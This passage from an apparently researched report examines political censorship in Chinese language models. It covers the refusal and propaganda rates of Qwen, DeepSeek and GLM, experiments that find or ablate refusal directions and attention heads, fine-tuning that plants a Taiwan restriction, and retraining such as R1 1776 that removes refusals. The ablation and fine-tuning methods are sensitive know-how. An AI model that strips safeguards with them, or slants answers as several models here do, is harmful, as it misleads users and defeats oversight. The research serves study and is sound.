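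Of the other 38 models, 29 scored within 10 points of zero, including all the leading Western ones. Four scored above 20: Ernie and Qwen3-8B at +74, Amazon's Nova at +38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at +21. Nova is an important exception because Amazon is American. Frank suggests that its training data may contain material about the Chinese Communist Party that produces this behaviour, but has no direct evidence. A score of +38 corresponds to about 12 of the 32 prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Meituan's score is less certain because the margin of error with 32 pairs can be around 20 points.

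Qwen3-8B scored +74 here but refused only 12.5% of the English prompts when Frank ran it locally, so these scores are not simple refusal rates and apparently include other kinds of censorship.

### Whether official statements are replacing refusals

Frank also compared three generations of Qwen on 16 Chinese prompts, all of them accusatory or provocative. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official propaganda). Yang and colleagues compared four generations of Qwen models that can read images, with 2,412 trials for each, half in Chinese and half in English. The table puts the two studies side by side:

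| Generation | Refused, Frank's text prompts | Slant score, Frank's text prompts | Refused, image study | Promoted the official account, image study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | not tested | not tested | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2% | 4.33 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 4.83 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 5.00 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Frank concludes that official framing has replaced refusal as the main form of control in the Qwen family. But with 16 prompts, the refusal rates of 6.2%, 25% and 0% amount to one, four and zero refusals, and a fall from four to zero would happen by chance about one time in ten. Two sizes of Qwen3.5 refused no prompts, which makes the fall more convincing, although the judge marked two of the larger model's answers as short scripts that looked like refusals.

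The slant scores come from a single AI judge, and in another part of the study Gemini labeled 45% of a set of answers evasive, while a human rater labeled only 16% evasive. Frank therefore treats the scores as a ranking, not as exact measurements. The ranking probably reflects real differences in slant, since the same Qwen models scored about 1 on the matching prompts about Western events.

Even if the scores are right, there were few refusals to replace, because Qwen2.5 already refused only one prompt. It also scored 4.33, and human raters found propaganda in 94% of the Chinese answers they read from it. The newer models seem to have strengthened a tendency that was already present in Qwen2.5.

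In the much larger image study, refusals also fell from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, by 4.4 points, while responses that promoted the official account rose by 28.2. Here too, slanted responses did not simply replace refusals. Most of the additional ones must have replaced ordinary descriptions or omissions. Newer models may also recognise more of the people and places in the photographs. Yang and colleagues found that slanted responses depend on recognition. When shown only a silhouette, the models still slanted 16.7% of their responses to a famous picture of the 1989 hunger strike, but none of their responses to a cat or a child.

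The newer models were slightly larger and wrote about four times as much, which gave them more room to add official claims. The main judge also missed more than half of the responses that human experts considered slanted. If it missed fewer in the long, explicit answers of the newer models, the true rise would be smaller than the one in the table. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain an increase from 5% to 33%.

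Both studies measured how far an answer favours the official position, but not whether its wording was scripted. A long, original essay defending the government would score as highly as a scripted answer. The studies are therefore evidence that Qwen's answers have become more slanted, and some of those answers may be scripted.

Tests from autumn 2026 show that not all other developers have followed Qwen. Aleph Alpha tested six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI with 967 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Jarvis AI reports that an automated judge rated only 17% to 41% of each model's answers as balanced, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. Some answers combined balance with advocacy, such as one in which Qwen 3.6 described censorship in the United States fairly evenly and then defended China's approach to governing the internet. But DeepSeek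 V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha has a commercial reason to emphasise such results, because it sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to foreign providers.

Ozerov's results, published two weeks later, are consistent on this point. Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions, but DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions. DeepSeek may even have shifted from scripted answers toward refusals. R1 gave scripted answers far more often than it refused. DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions, and V4 Pro refuses roughly 65% of Aleph Alpha's. The questions and languages differed, so these figures do not reliably show a trend, but they do not suggest that DeepSeek is abandoning refusals.

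CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026) reported that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. This fits the other findings on Qwen, but a model can fail to acknowledge an event by refusing to answer, denying it or leaving it out, so the result cannot help settle whether one of these behaviors has replaced another.

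A model's responses also depend on how it is used. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what the test expected of them. Chinese models usually refused less and endorsed official positions less often when Ozerov ran them inside software for coding agents. A refusal rate from a chat test may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves as an agent.

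### The mixed record of the GLM models

Some of Zhipu's GLM models are the clearest exceptions among Chinese models. Human raters judged 88% of GLM-4-9B's answers to Frank's Chinese prompts accurate. The other 12% were refusals, and none were propaganda. The raters judged 78% of answers from a small model distilled from R1 to be propaganda and none to be accurate. Even Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model that Frank used as a Western comparison, was accurate only 34% of the time and mostly evaded the questions. The GLM figure is based on 32 answers to 16 prompts, so it could be off by several points, but the gap between GLM-4-9B and the other Chinese models is much larger than that.

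A newer model from the same company can be just as direct. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, the model began its answer with "Yes" and wrote that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers have documented the violations extensively.

Other GLM models behave very differently. GLM-Z1, the reasoning model that answered freely in English, scored 3.75 for slant in Chinese, compared with 1.08 for GLM-4-9B. Mendès France found propaganda or refusals in 64% of the Chinese answers and 47% of the English answers from the GLM model that Mistral offers to its customers. The publication Lingua Sinica asked GLM-4.7 several sensitive questions and got no proper answer to any. The model tended to stop its reasoning and its answer as soon as it identified something sensitive, such as a mention of activists.

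Either a service filter or a model trained to give up at that point could produce such an abrupt stop. A Zhipu filter is a less likely cause for the version on Mistral's service, where the restrictions were also common in English. GLM-4-9B discussed these subjects accurately in Chinese, so a Chinese company could release such weights while the Interim Measures were in force. The rules alone therefore do not determine how a downloaded model responds. The differences between developers, and between models from the same developer, must come partly from developers' training choices.

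## Measurements and interventions inside the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations while it processes a question, change them, and see whether the response changes. Such experiments indicate that restricted models encode at least some of the facts they leave out of their answers, and that the mechanism behind the refusals is partly separate from those facts. But the restriction depends on many components acting together, and they are arranged differently in different models. Weakening the restriction sometimes produces an invented answer instead of a true one.

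### Finding and removing a direction

To find a direction for refusal, researchers run the model on a set of prompts that it refuses and a set that it answers. They record the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model responds, and average them within each set. Subtracting the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused prompts gives a vector that points from answering towards refusing. They then divide this vector by its length to get a unit vector v.

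To remove this direction from a list of activations h, they calculate

h' = h − a(h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and a sets the strength of the removal.

A layer's activations usually run to thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the average is (6, 2) for refused prompts and (2, −1) for answered ones, the difference is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with h = (5, 5) has h·v = 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. With a = 1,

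h' = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8)

The dot product of h' and v is zero, so h' has no component along the refusal direction. The part of h perpendicular to this direction is unchanged. Later layers can add a component along this direction again, so researchers often repeat the removal at every layer.

Values of a above 1 reverse the signal, because the amount left along v is (1 − a) times the original. With a = 2, the 7 becomes −7, and with a = 8, it becomes −49. Some of the experiments below use interventions of this strength under the name "removal". Steering is simpler, since it adds or subtracts a chosen amount of v whatever h contains.

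The single-direction account of refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that removing one direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings that complicated this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had stopped it from refusing.

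Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or declining a question too vague to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet in all three models they tested, adding almost any of the 11 made the model refuse more requests, harmful or not, and the refusals differed mainly in wording from one direction to another.

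Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing a direction calculated from a single category stopped at most about 14% of refusals in a mixed test, while removing one calculated from all 11 categories stopped 81%. Elsewhere, Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core and that each also has its own features. None of the 11 categories was about Chinese politics, so their results don't show whether political refusals use the same core.

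### Refusing and skipping the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans looked for two directions, one for refusing and one for skipping the reasoning. For the first, they needed a score for how strongly a model tends to refuse each prompt. They had the model write five short continuations and used software to search each one for stock phrases. A clear refusal scored 1, clear compliance scored −1, and partial or doubtful cases fell in between. The score for a prompt x combines these values with the probability of each continuation s:

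refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

where f(s) is the value the software assigned. Prompts with stronger scores then counted for more in the averages. The researchers also measured both averages from a neutral point, the mean activation for prompts that scored close to zero.

The tests of this direction covered eight non-reasoning models and used harmful and harmless requests, but no separate set of political questions. Subtracting the direction cut the probability of refusing harmful requests to 16% or less on a standard benchmark. Adding it made the models refuse between 47% and 100% of ordinary instructions, up from 3% or less. When the direction's signal was set to zero, the models refused about half of the harmful requests.

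When the researchers added the refusal direction to Meta's Llama 2 and asked for a haiku, the model declined on the grounds that it could not promote violence, hate or discrimination. When they added the direction at a slightly lower strength, it declined but then wrote the haiku. The request was harmless, so the model must have produced its explanation to fit the refusal. This is another reason to be cautious about the explanations that reasoning models write before they refuse.

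The direction for skipped reasoning was easier to score, because the line break after the opening think marker already shows whether the model will reason. A single break leads to reasoning, and a double break leads to an empty trace. Cyberey and Evans subtracted the probability of a single break from that of a double break, so a prompt with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively would score 0.8.

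They looked for this direction in the seven-billion-parameter distilled model and tested it on about 2,200 prompts from other datasets. Each prompt's projection onto the direction closely matched its score, and politically sensitive prompts had the largest projections on average. Subtracting the direction made the model more likely to reason, and adding it made the model more likely to produce an empty trace.

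The steered answers were fuller but not always correct. When asked what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the unmodified model gave its canned refusal. With the direction subtracted, it described demonstrations by students and workers, tanks and deaths. But it misdated the start of the protests to that day instead of April, and it mentioned rubber bullets but not the gunfire. When asked for arguments that Taiwan should break from China, the model at first skipped its reasoning and gave the official position. Weak steering restored the reasoning, but much of the answer still treated Taiwan as part of China. Stronger steering produced a case for independence, but the trace included the false claim that Taiwan won international recognition as a nation in 1971, the year its government lost China's seat at the United Nations.

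In another example, the researchers asked for code words to mock Xi Jinping. Steering restored the reasoning, but the model still refused, in different words, so restoring the reasoning does not always remove the refusal. It is unclear how often this happens, because Cyberey and Evans measured the effect on the line breaks across many prompts but give only a few examples of the answers. Some of the errors may also come from the model's small size, since small models can get history wrong without any restriction.

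### Why a perfect probe proves little

A probe's accuracy on a model's activations can be weak evidence that the model has a special representation of the subject, though many studies rely on it. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (March 2026), Frank trained probes to distinguish 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party from 24 matched prompts on other subjects. In all nine open-weight models, the probes classified every prompt correctly at every layer tested. But probes that distinguished food from technology, and geography from music, also scored 100%. So did probes trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels, in all but the earliest layers.

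The reason is the number of dimensions. A linear probe is a set of weights chosen to give a positive total for one group of prompts and a negative total for the other. In Qwen3-8B, each prompt supplies 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 weights to fit only 48 prompts. With so many weights, it can nearly always separate the two groups, whatever the labels are. Similarly, a straight line can separate three dots on paper however they are divided between two colours, as long as the dots are not in a row. With four dots, some colourings cannot be separated.

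A better test uses subjects the probe has not seen. Frank trained probes on five of six sensitive subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 94% to 100% across the eight models tested this way. A similar test with shuffled labels gave about 50%, no better than guessing. The real scores are somewhat inflated, because Frank reports the best layer for each model and each test used only two to eight prompts. Averaged over the middle and later layers, accuracy was 79% for GLM-4-9B and 83% for Phi-4-mini, but it stayed close to the best-layer score in the other six models. Even so, the probes clearly detected something the subjects share.

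The politically sensitive prompts may have only China in common. Frank's control prompts covered subjects unconnected with the Communist Party. Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026), an April follow-up, pairs a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall in 1989. A probe that detected only whether a prompt was about China would pass such a test without representing political sensitivity. Harmless questions about Chinese food or geography would be a useful control. The follow-up gives some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the same keyword got different scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt used it, but that comparison used only 17 prompts.

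Casademunt and colleagues avoided the problem by training a probe to distinguish true from false statements on unrelated subjects, then applying it to Qwen3's answers about censored subjects. The probe detected many of the false answers. It could not have relied on the subject, because both the true and the false answers were about Chinese politics. This suggests that the model represents some difference between its true and false answers, which is better evidence of withheld knowledge than a probe's ability to recognise a topic.

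### Detecting a subject and routing it to a response

Frank explains censorship in three stages. The model detects a subject, routes it to a type of response (such as a plain answer, a refusal or an official statement), and then writes the response. On this account, post-training mostly changes the routing and leaves the model's factual knowledge in place.

The best evidence for the distinction is that models that detect the same subjects can respond to them very differently. Probes work about as well on GLM-4-9B, which mostly answers Chinese political questions accurately, as on the Qwen and distilled DeepSeek models that answer with propaganda. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also detects these subjects, but it refused none of Frank's political prompts in English and about 6% in Chinese. Detecting a subject is evidently not enough to cause a refusal, so something in each model's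 training must link detection to refusal.

It is less clear that routing is a separate process inside the model. Frank calls the three stages a descriptive framework and accepts that other arrangements could produce the same results. Frank's test for routing is that an intervention should change the response while leaving detection intact. The main experiments in the March paper do not meet this test, because they remove the average difference between sensitive and control prompts, which the probes use for detection. If refusals then disappear, the response depends on detecting the subject, but the experiment has not isolated any later step.

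### What the ablations changed

Frank reports that removing the political direction eliminated censorship in four models and that three of them then answered accurately. The March paper's own figures support a much weaker claim. People coded 32 responses under each of three conditions, in a panel that combined several models. Converted from percentages, the results were:

| Response | Unmodified | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
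|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented content | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, which is two more answers out of 32 and could easily be chance. Evasive answers fell by two. The changes were small partly because most of the unmodified models' answers were already at least partly accurate, which left little censorship for the ablation to remove. The table shows no increase in invented content, so the ablation did no obvious damage.

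The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, did change, but its answers were almost all wrong. It wrote about Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square, and about Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a political movement under Mao. Frank writes that 72% of its responses gave the wrong event or date, but in the table of 96 responses the total is 59% (39% wrong event, 20% wrong date). The higher figure seems to include vague responses that lost the subject. Another 19% were incoherent, and 1% were accurate.

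Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the signal that triggers censorship, so that removing one removes the other. A simpler possibility is that the intervention was too strong. Frank used strengths from 2 to 20, which reversed and enlarged the signal instead of just removing it. Because the direction pointed from subjects such as the Berlin Wall towards subjects such as Tiananmen Square, pushing hard the other way might well make the model write about famous events outside China, and pushing harder still might make it incoherent. Repeating the experiment at a strength of exactly 1, which would remove the signal without reversing it, would help to decide between these explanations.

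Casademunt and colleagues repeatedly asked two other Qwen3 models the same questions, without changing the models' weights or activations. On the treatment of the Uyghurs, for example, the models usually gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. They must therefore hold the facts in some form, so Qwen3-8B's failure does not show that Qwen models lack them.

The effect on refusals also depended heavily on how Frank calculated the direction. A direction based only on Tiananmen prompts reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. A direction based on eight subjects reduced its refusals on a broader set by only about 4 percentage points, from 23.6% to about 19%. Unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed refusals by at most 2.8 points in this model, so the broad direction had only a slightly larger effect than an arbitrary one.

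Frank had also used four of the eight Tiananmen prompts to choose the strength, which could have inflated the first result. Frank ran a second test with separate prompts and considers the problem solved. But the unmodified model refused none of the new prompts, so there were no refusals to eliminate.

The April study is more convincing. It used eight prompts on each of 15 subjects, and Qwen3-8B refused all eight about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112. As Frank subtracted more of the direction, the Tiananmen refusals fell steadily to zero. Adding it made the model refuse prompts it had previously answered, although some subjects needed much more of it than others and the model never consistently refused a few. Software counted these refusals, and a human check found that it missed some. Still, the steady change under both subtraction and addition is good evidence that the signal helps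 cause refusals.

### Political and safety refusals

Political and safety refusals can be removed separately only if they rely on different mechanisms. Frank compared the directions for the two kinds of refusal in five models. In four of them (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini, Yi and a model distilled from R1), the cosine similarity was close to zero at almost every depth, so the directions were nearly unrelated.

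The result for GLM-4-9B is disputed. The similarity in its early layers was 0.93, which would make the two directions almost the same, but it fell to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero, when Frank used a broader set of political prompts. These measurements are sensitive to the choice and number of prompts. For Yi, the estimate fell from 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts to 0.06 with 120 pairs.

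Two directions at right angles can also affect each other, because later layers can combine their signals in ways that the angle does not capture. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a study of refusal in Gemma, notes that Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter test of independence for this reason. Qwen3-8B may be an example. Frank writes that removing its safety direction also removes political censorship, although the two directions are nearly unrelated. But the table shows only a partial effect, with 35% of the responses still refusals and 23% evasive.

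*Refusal Steering* tested the separation more directly. Its researchers calculated a direction from political prompts that Qwen3 models refused and a wide range of prompts that they answered, including mathematics and ordinary conversation. They then subtracted it and counted refusals of both political and harmful prompts:

| Qwen3 model | Political prompts refused, before and after | Harmful prompts refused, before and after |
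|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion, non-reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

In the largest model, political refusals fell sharply while safety refusals stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a large model has room to represent different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one merges them. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the large model. They tried eight combinations of method and training prompts on it, and seven of them reduced its refusals of harmful prompts to between 81% and 92%. They tested the small models only with the eighth, which had worked best on the large one. A separate search on the small models might have preserved more of their safety refusals.

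The best method differed from simple subtraction in one important way. It gave less weight to patterns that already vary a lot among ordinary answers, since those are poor evidence of refusal. For a difference in averages Δ, it calculated

v ∝ (Σ + λI)<sup>−1</sup> Δ

where Σ records how the activations for answered prompts vary, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The method also gave more weight to prompts with clearer refusals. That such choices moved safety refusals by up to 18 points suggests that much of the apparent overlap between political and safety refusals comes from imprecise estimates of the direction.

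The separation was incomplete even in the 80-billion-parameter model. With the direction added, the model refused nearly 50% of political questions from around the world, up from 25%, with little effect on ordinary requests. When the researchers tried to make the model refuse every political question, it also refused most ordinary requests. Subtracting the direction lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%. The researchers did not check whether the model's answers to political questions it had previously refused were true.

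*Refusal Steering* also reports that the ten largest numbers in the direction made up only 1.9% of its total size. This is not evidence against the single-direction account, although the paper treats it as such, because one direction can be spread over thousands of numbers. In the example at the start of this section, v = (0.8, 0.6) uses both available numbers and is still one direction. Better evidence that refusal has several parts comes from removing directions one at a time, as Joad and colleagues did, or from disabling parts of the model.

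Directions also fail to transfer between models. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals went from five to four out of 48, and the similarity between the two models' own directions was 0.004. Researchers must therefore find the direction again for each model. This failure doesn't show that the two models handle censorship differently, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to store the same concept in the same numbers.

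### Attention heads

*How Alignment Routes* looks for the components that turn a detected subject into a refusal. It focuses on attention heads, small parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

To test a head, Frank took pairs of similar prompts, one sensitive and one not, and recorded the start of the model's answer to the ordinary prompt. This text is less likely to follow the sensitive prompt. Frank measured the gap as

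G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

where ℓ is the average loss on that text after the sensitive prompt s or the control prompt c. Frank then ran the sensitive prompt again, but replaced one head's activations with those from the control prompt. If the gap shrank, the head had carried information that mattered. The reverse swap tested whether the head's activations from the sensitive prompt could make the ordinary answer less likely. Suppose the losses are 3 and 1, so that the gap is 2. A swap that lowers the first loss to 2.98 closes 1% of the gap.

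One head in the middle of Qwen3-8B did best on the two tests combined. It closed 1.13% of the gap in one direction and opened 0.34% in the other. These effects are tiny, but none of 10,000 random rearrangements of the signs gave a result as strong, so they are not noise. Frank tested only ten heads this way, so a stronger one may exist.

The head seems to act as a trigger. Disabling it reduced the contribution of five of the six later heads that Frank examined, and increased that of the sixth. The first head's direct contribution to the output is less than 1%, which ranks 292nd among all the heads, so a search for only the largest direct contributions would miss it. Frank found a similar arrangement in Phi-4-mini and in a small Gemma model, though in different places and with fewer of the later heads affected. In Qwen3-8B, the components between the attention layers also supplied about 23%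 of the measured signal on a varied set of political prompts, and about 61% when the prompts covered a single subject.

None of these measurements shows that disabling the head would change what a user reads. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini with harmful requests. An early test counted refusals automatically, and a later one used human reviewers who did not know which condition they were judging:

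| Disabled in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automated count | Refusals, human count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| The trigger head | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the same layer | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| 26 heads | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |
| Ten heads in several layers | not tested | 8 of 33 |

Disabling the trigger alone barely reduced refusals. Disabling larger groups of heads across several layers reduced them much more, so no single head controls refusal on its own in this model. Disabling the ten heads had a larger effect than disabling the 26, perhaps because some of the 26 work against refusal, although the difference of six responses could also be chance. In the small Gemma model, disabling a large group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29.

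These counts cover safety refusals in an American model. For Chinese politics, Frank has evidence of a trigger inside Qwen3-8B but no equivalent count of refusals with the head disabled. The trigger may not mean that disabling the head would reduce refusals, because Gemma also had a trigger by the internal measures and still refused almost everything with its head disabled.

The follow-up does help show when a refusal becomes likely. In Qwen3-8B, the signal favouring a refusal was almost the same at the last token of the question as at the first token of the response, so the model had largely computed it before it began to respond. Cyberey and Evans's direction for skipped reasoning likewise depends on activations from before the trace begins. But if a model writes a trace, the trace can still change the answer, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found for safety refusals.

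Single heads also seem to matter less in larger models. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, using a related test that weakens the detection signal in one head at a time. In every family, the strongest effect of any head was smaller in the larger model. In Qwen2.5 it fell from 0.906 with 7 billion parameters to 0.016 with 72 billion. None of the experiments on directions or heads examined the internals of the full R1, which is much larger still.

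## Experiments that add or remove the behaviour by further training

Outsiders can continue training an open-weight model after its release. Researchers have done this to add a political restriction to a model, and companies have done it to publish versions of R1 and Qwen that no longer refuse. Refusals are easy to add or remove this way, but it is much harder to show that a model that has stopped refusing now gives accurate answers.

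### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter Alibaba model, to give restricted responses to questions about Taiwan. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that other researchers had compiled to teach models to reason, plus between one and 30 Taiwan questions from their own collection of prompts that R1 restricts, each with an empty trace and a scripted answer. The model went through the whole set five times. The researchers then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was restricted.

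With 30 scripted examples, less than 3% of the training set, the model restricted 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). With ten, about 1% of the set, it restricted 82%. Choosing ten scripts to cover different aspects of the subject made little difference (84.5%). When the researchers replaced the scripted answers in the original ten examples with R1's stock refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%, slightly higher than with 30 scripts.

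The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise, which is consistent with how the training loss is calculated. The judge could also account for part of the gap, since a stock refusal is easy to recognise but a half-scripted answer might be mistaken for a real one. R1 gives scripted answers far more often than refusals, so DeepSeek does not seem to have simply chosen the quickest method.

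The added examples had little effect on the model's scores in mathematics and science:

| Taiwan examples added | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH 500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 10% and 20% is three problems. The MATH 500 score fell by about three points, but it fell as much after training on one example as on 30, so the cause is probably random variation between training runs. A buyer who checked only such benchmarks would not notice the restriction.

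This experiment shows that a few examples are enough, but not that DeepSeek used only a few. It covered one subject and one small model, and used only supervised fine-tuning, while DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning. Alibaba had also already post-trained the starting model, and Frank found that Qwen2.5 models slant their answers about Chinese politics, so the 30 examples may have strengthened an existing tendency.

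### Empty traces on science questions

Naseh and colleagues also gave the model 200 prompts on ten other political subjects that R1 restricts. The more Taiwan examples they had added, the more of these prompts the model restricted. It also increasingly answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without writing any reasoning, though the researchers point out that those answers were not necessarily wrong.

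This probably happened because very few training examples showed where the restriction should end. The training set had long traces for reasoning problems and empty ones for questions about Taiwan. Many rules fit those examples, including "skip the reasoning when the question is about Chinese politics" and "skip the reasoning when the question asks for an explanation". Ordinary political questions with ordinary answers would have ruled out the first rule, and explanatory questions with full traces would have ruled out the second.

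This makes it risky to infer DeepSeek's intentions from R1's behaviour. R1 restricted every question in 66 of the 96 categories that Naseh and colleagues tested, but DeepSeek may have trained it to refuse on far fewer subjects, and the refusals could then have spread to the rest. The same kind of spread could explain why DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, which probably wasn't on any list of banned subjects.

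An empty trace alone is also weak evidence of censorship. If restricted examples can make a model skip its reasoning on chemistry, some of the unnamed queries in DeepSeek's warning about skipped reasoning may have nothing to do with politics. The content of the answer distinguishes a restriction from a side effect. An empty trace followed by a paragraph on China's sacred territory clearly indicates a restriction, but one followed by a short, correct answer about acids does not.

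### The first few tokens

A restriction that works through a stock opening requires training to change only a few predictions. Qi, Panda and colleagues described this pattern for ordinary safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared safety-trained chat models with the base models they came from, and measured how far the two models' predictions differed at each position in a response to a harmful request. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

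D<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> P<sub>t</sub>(x) log [P<sub>t</sub>(x) / Q<sub>t</sub>(x)]

Here P<sub>t</sub>(x) is the probability the chat model gives to token x at position t, and Q<sub>t</sub>(x) is the base model's probability for the same token. Suppose there are only two possible first words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives the refusing word a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.65. If both models give the same probabilities later in the response, the divergence there is zero.

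The researchers found that most of the divergence was in the first few tokens. Base models with no safety training also tended to refuse harmful requests when the researchers began the models' answers with a few words of refusal. Much of what safety training added was therefore the opening words of a refusal, and a model that got past them often complied.

A reasoning model's output has two openings, one at the start of the trace and one at the start of the final answer. The distilled models that Cyberey and Evans studied are an extreme case of dependence on the first opening, since one token largely settled whether the model reasoned. Later work has also found changes beyond the opening. Frank traced Qwen3-8B's refusal signal to the question, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's decision developed over the trace. How shallow a refusal is seems to depend on how the developer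 trained the model.

If R1's restriction is mostly a learned way of opening its answers, the facts it blocks should still be in the weights, and retraining should remove the restriction fairly easily.

### R1 1776

The American search company Perplexity made the first prominent attempt to remove the refusals by further training in February 2025, when it released R1 1776, a retrained version of the full R1. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 restricted subjects and built a system to detect restricted responses in several languages, which it used to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered such responses. The company found that accurate, well-reasoned answers to those prompts were among the hardest things to obtain, and it has not disclosed its exact sources for them.

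Perplexity's model card for R1 1776 describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to measure how likely a model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This tests willingness to answer more than accuracy. Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 performed about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

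Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 on their 10,030 restricted prompts through Perplexity's API and found no restricted responses. The original R1, when prompted to start its reasoning, still restricted 215 responses (about 2%), so retraining ended the refusals more completely than prompting did.

The comparison of factual accuracy favoured the original model. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers asked two OpenAI models which of the two answers was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 chose it in 62.5%. If the two versions of R1 were equally good, a result as uneven as 58% would occur less than once in ten thousand tries.

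One prompt was about Qin Yongmin, a veteran Chinese dissident. R1 1776 wrongly described Qin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. The original R1 correctly traced Qin's activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described Qin as a signatory of the charter. R1 1776's errors place Qin in the two best-known episodes of Chinese dissent. Training on thousands of candid answers about such episodes might well lead a model to mention them where they don't belong, but one answer is too little evidence of a pattern.

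The preferences need some caution, since they show which answer a judge preferred but not how many errors either contained. The judges also had no documents to check the answers against, so they relied on what they had learned in training. R1 1776 ran on Perplexity's servers, where different settings could have affected its answers. In about 70% of cases, GPT-4.1 judged the original R1 closer to the answers of o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model, which Naseh and colleagues treat as a sign that R1 1776 may be more biased. That is weaker evidence, because an answer can differ from an OpenAI model's without being biased.

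The prompts in this comparison were all in English, so it doesn't show how R1 1776 behaves in Chinese. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* also tested Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The model performed well at full precision, but a compressed copy gave refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions.

Compression could undo small changes from retraining. Suppose retraining moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. If compression then rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. Real compression is more refined than this, but it could bring back a restriction that retraining had removed in the same way. Most people who run large models at home use compressed copies, so test results from the full-precision weights may not apply to the model they have.

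Microsoft also retrained R1 and released the result, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. It wanted the model to answer questions on subjects that R1 blocks and to produce less harmful output, so it trained the model toward fewer political refusals and more safety refusals.

### New versions of Qwen

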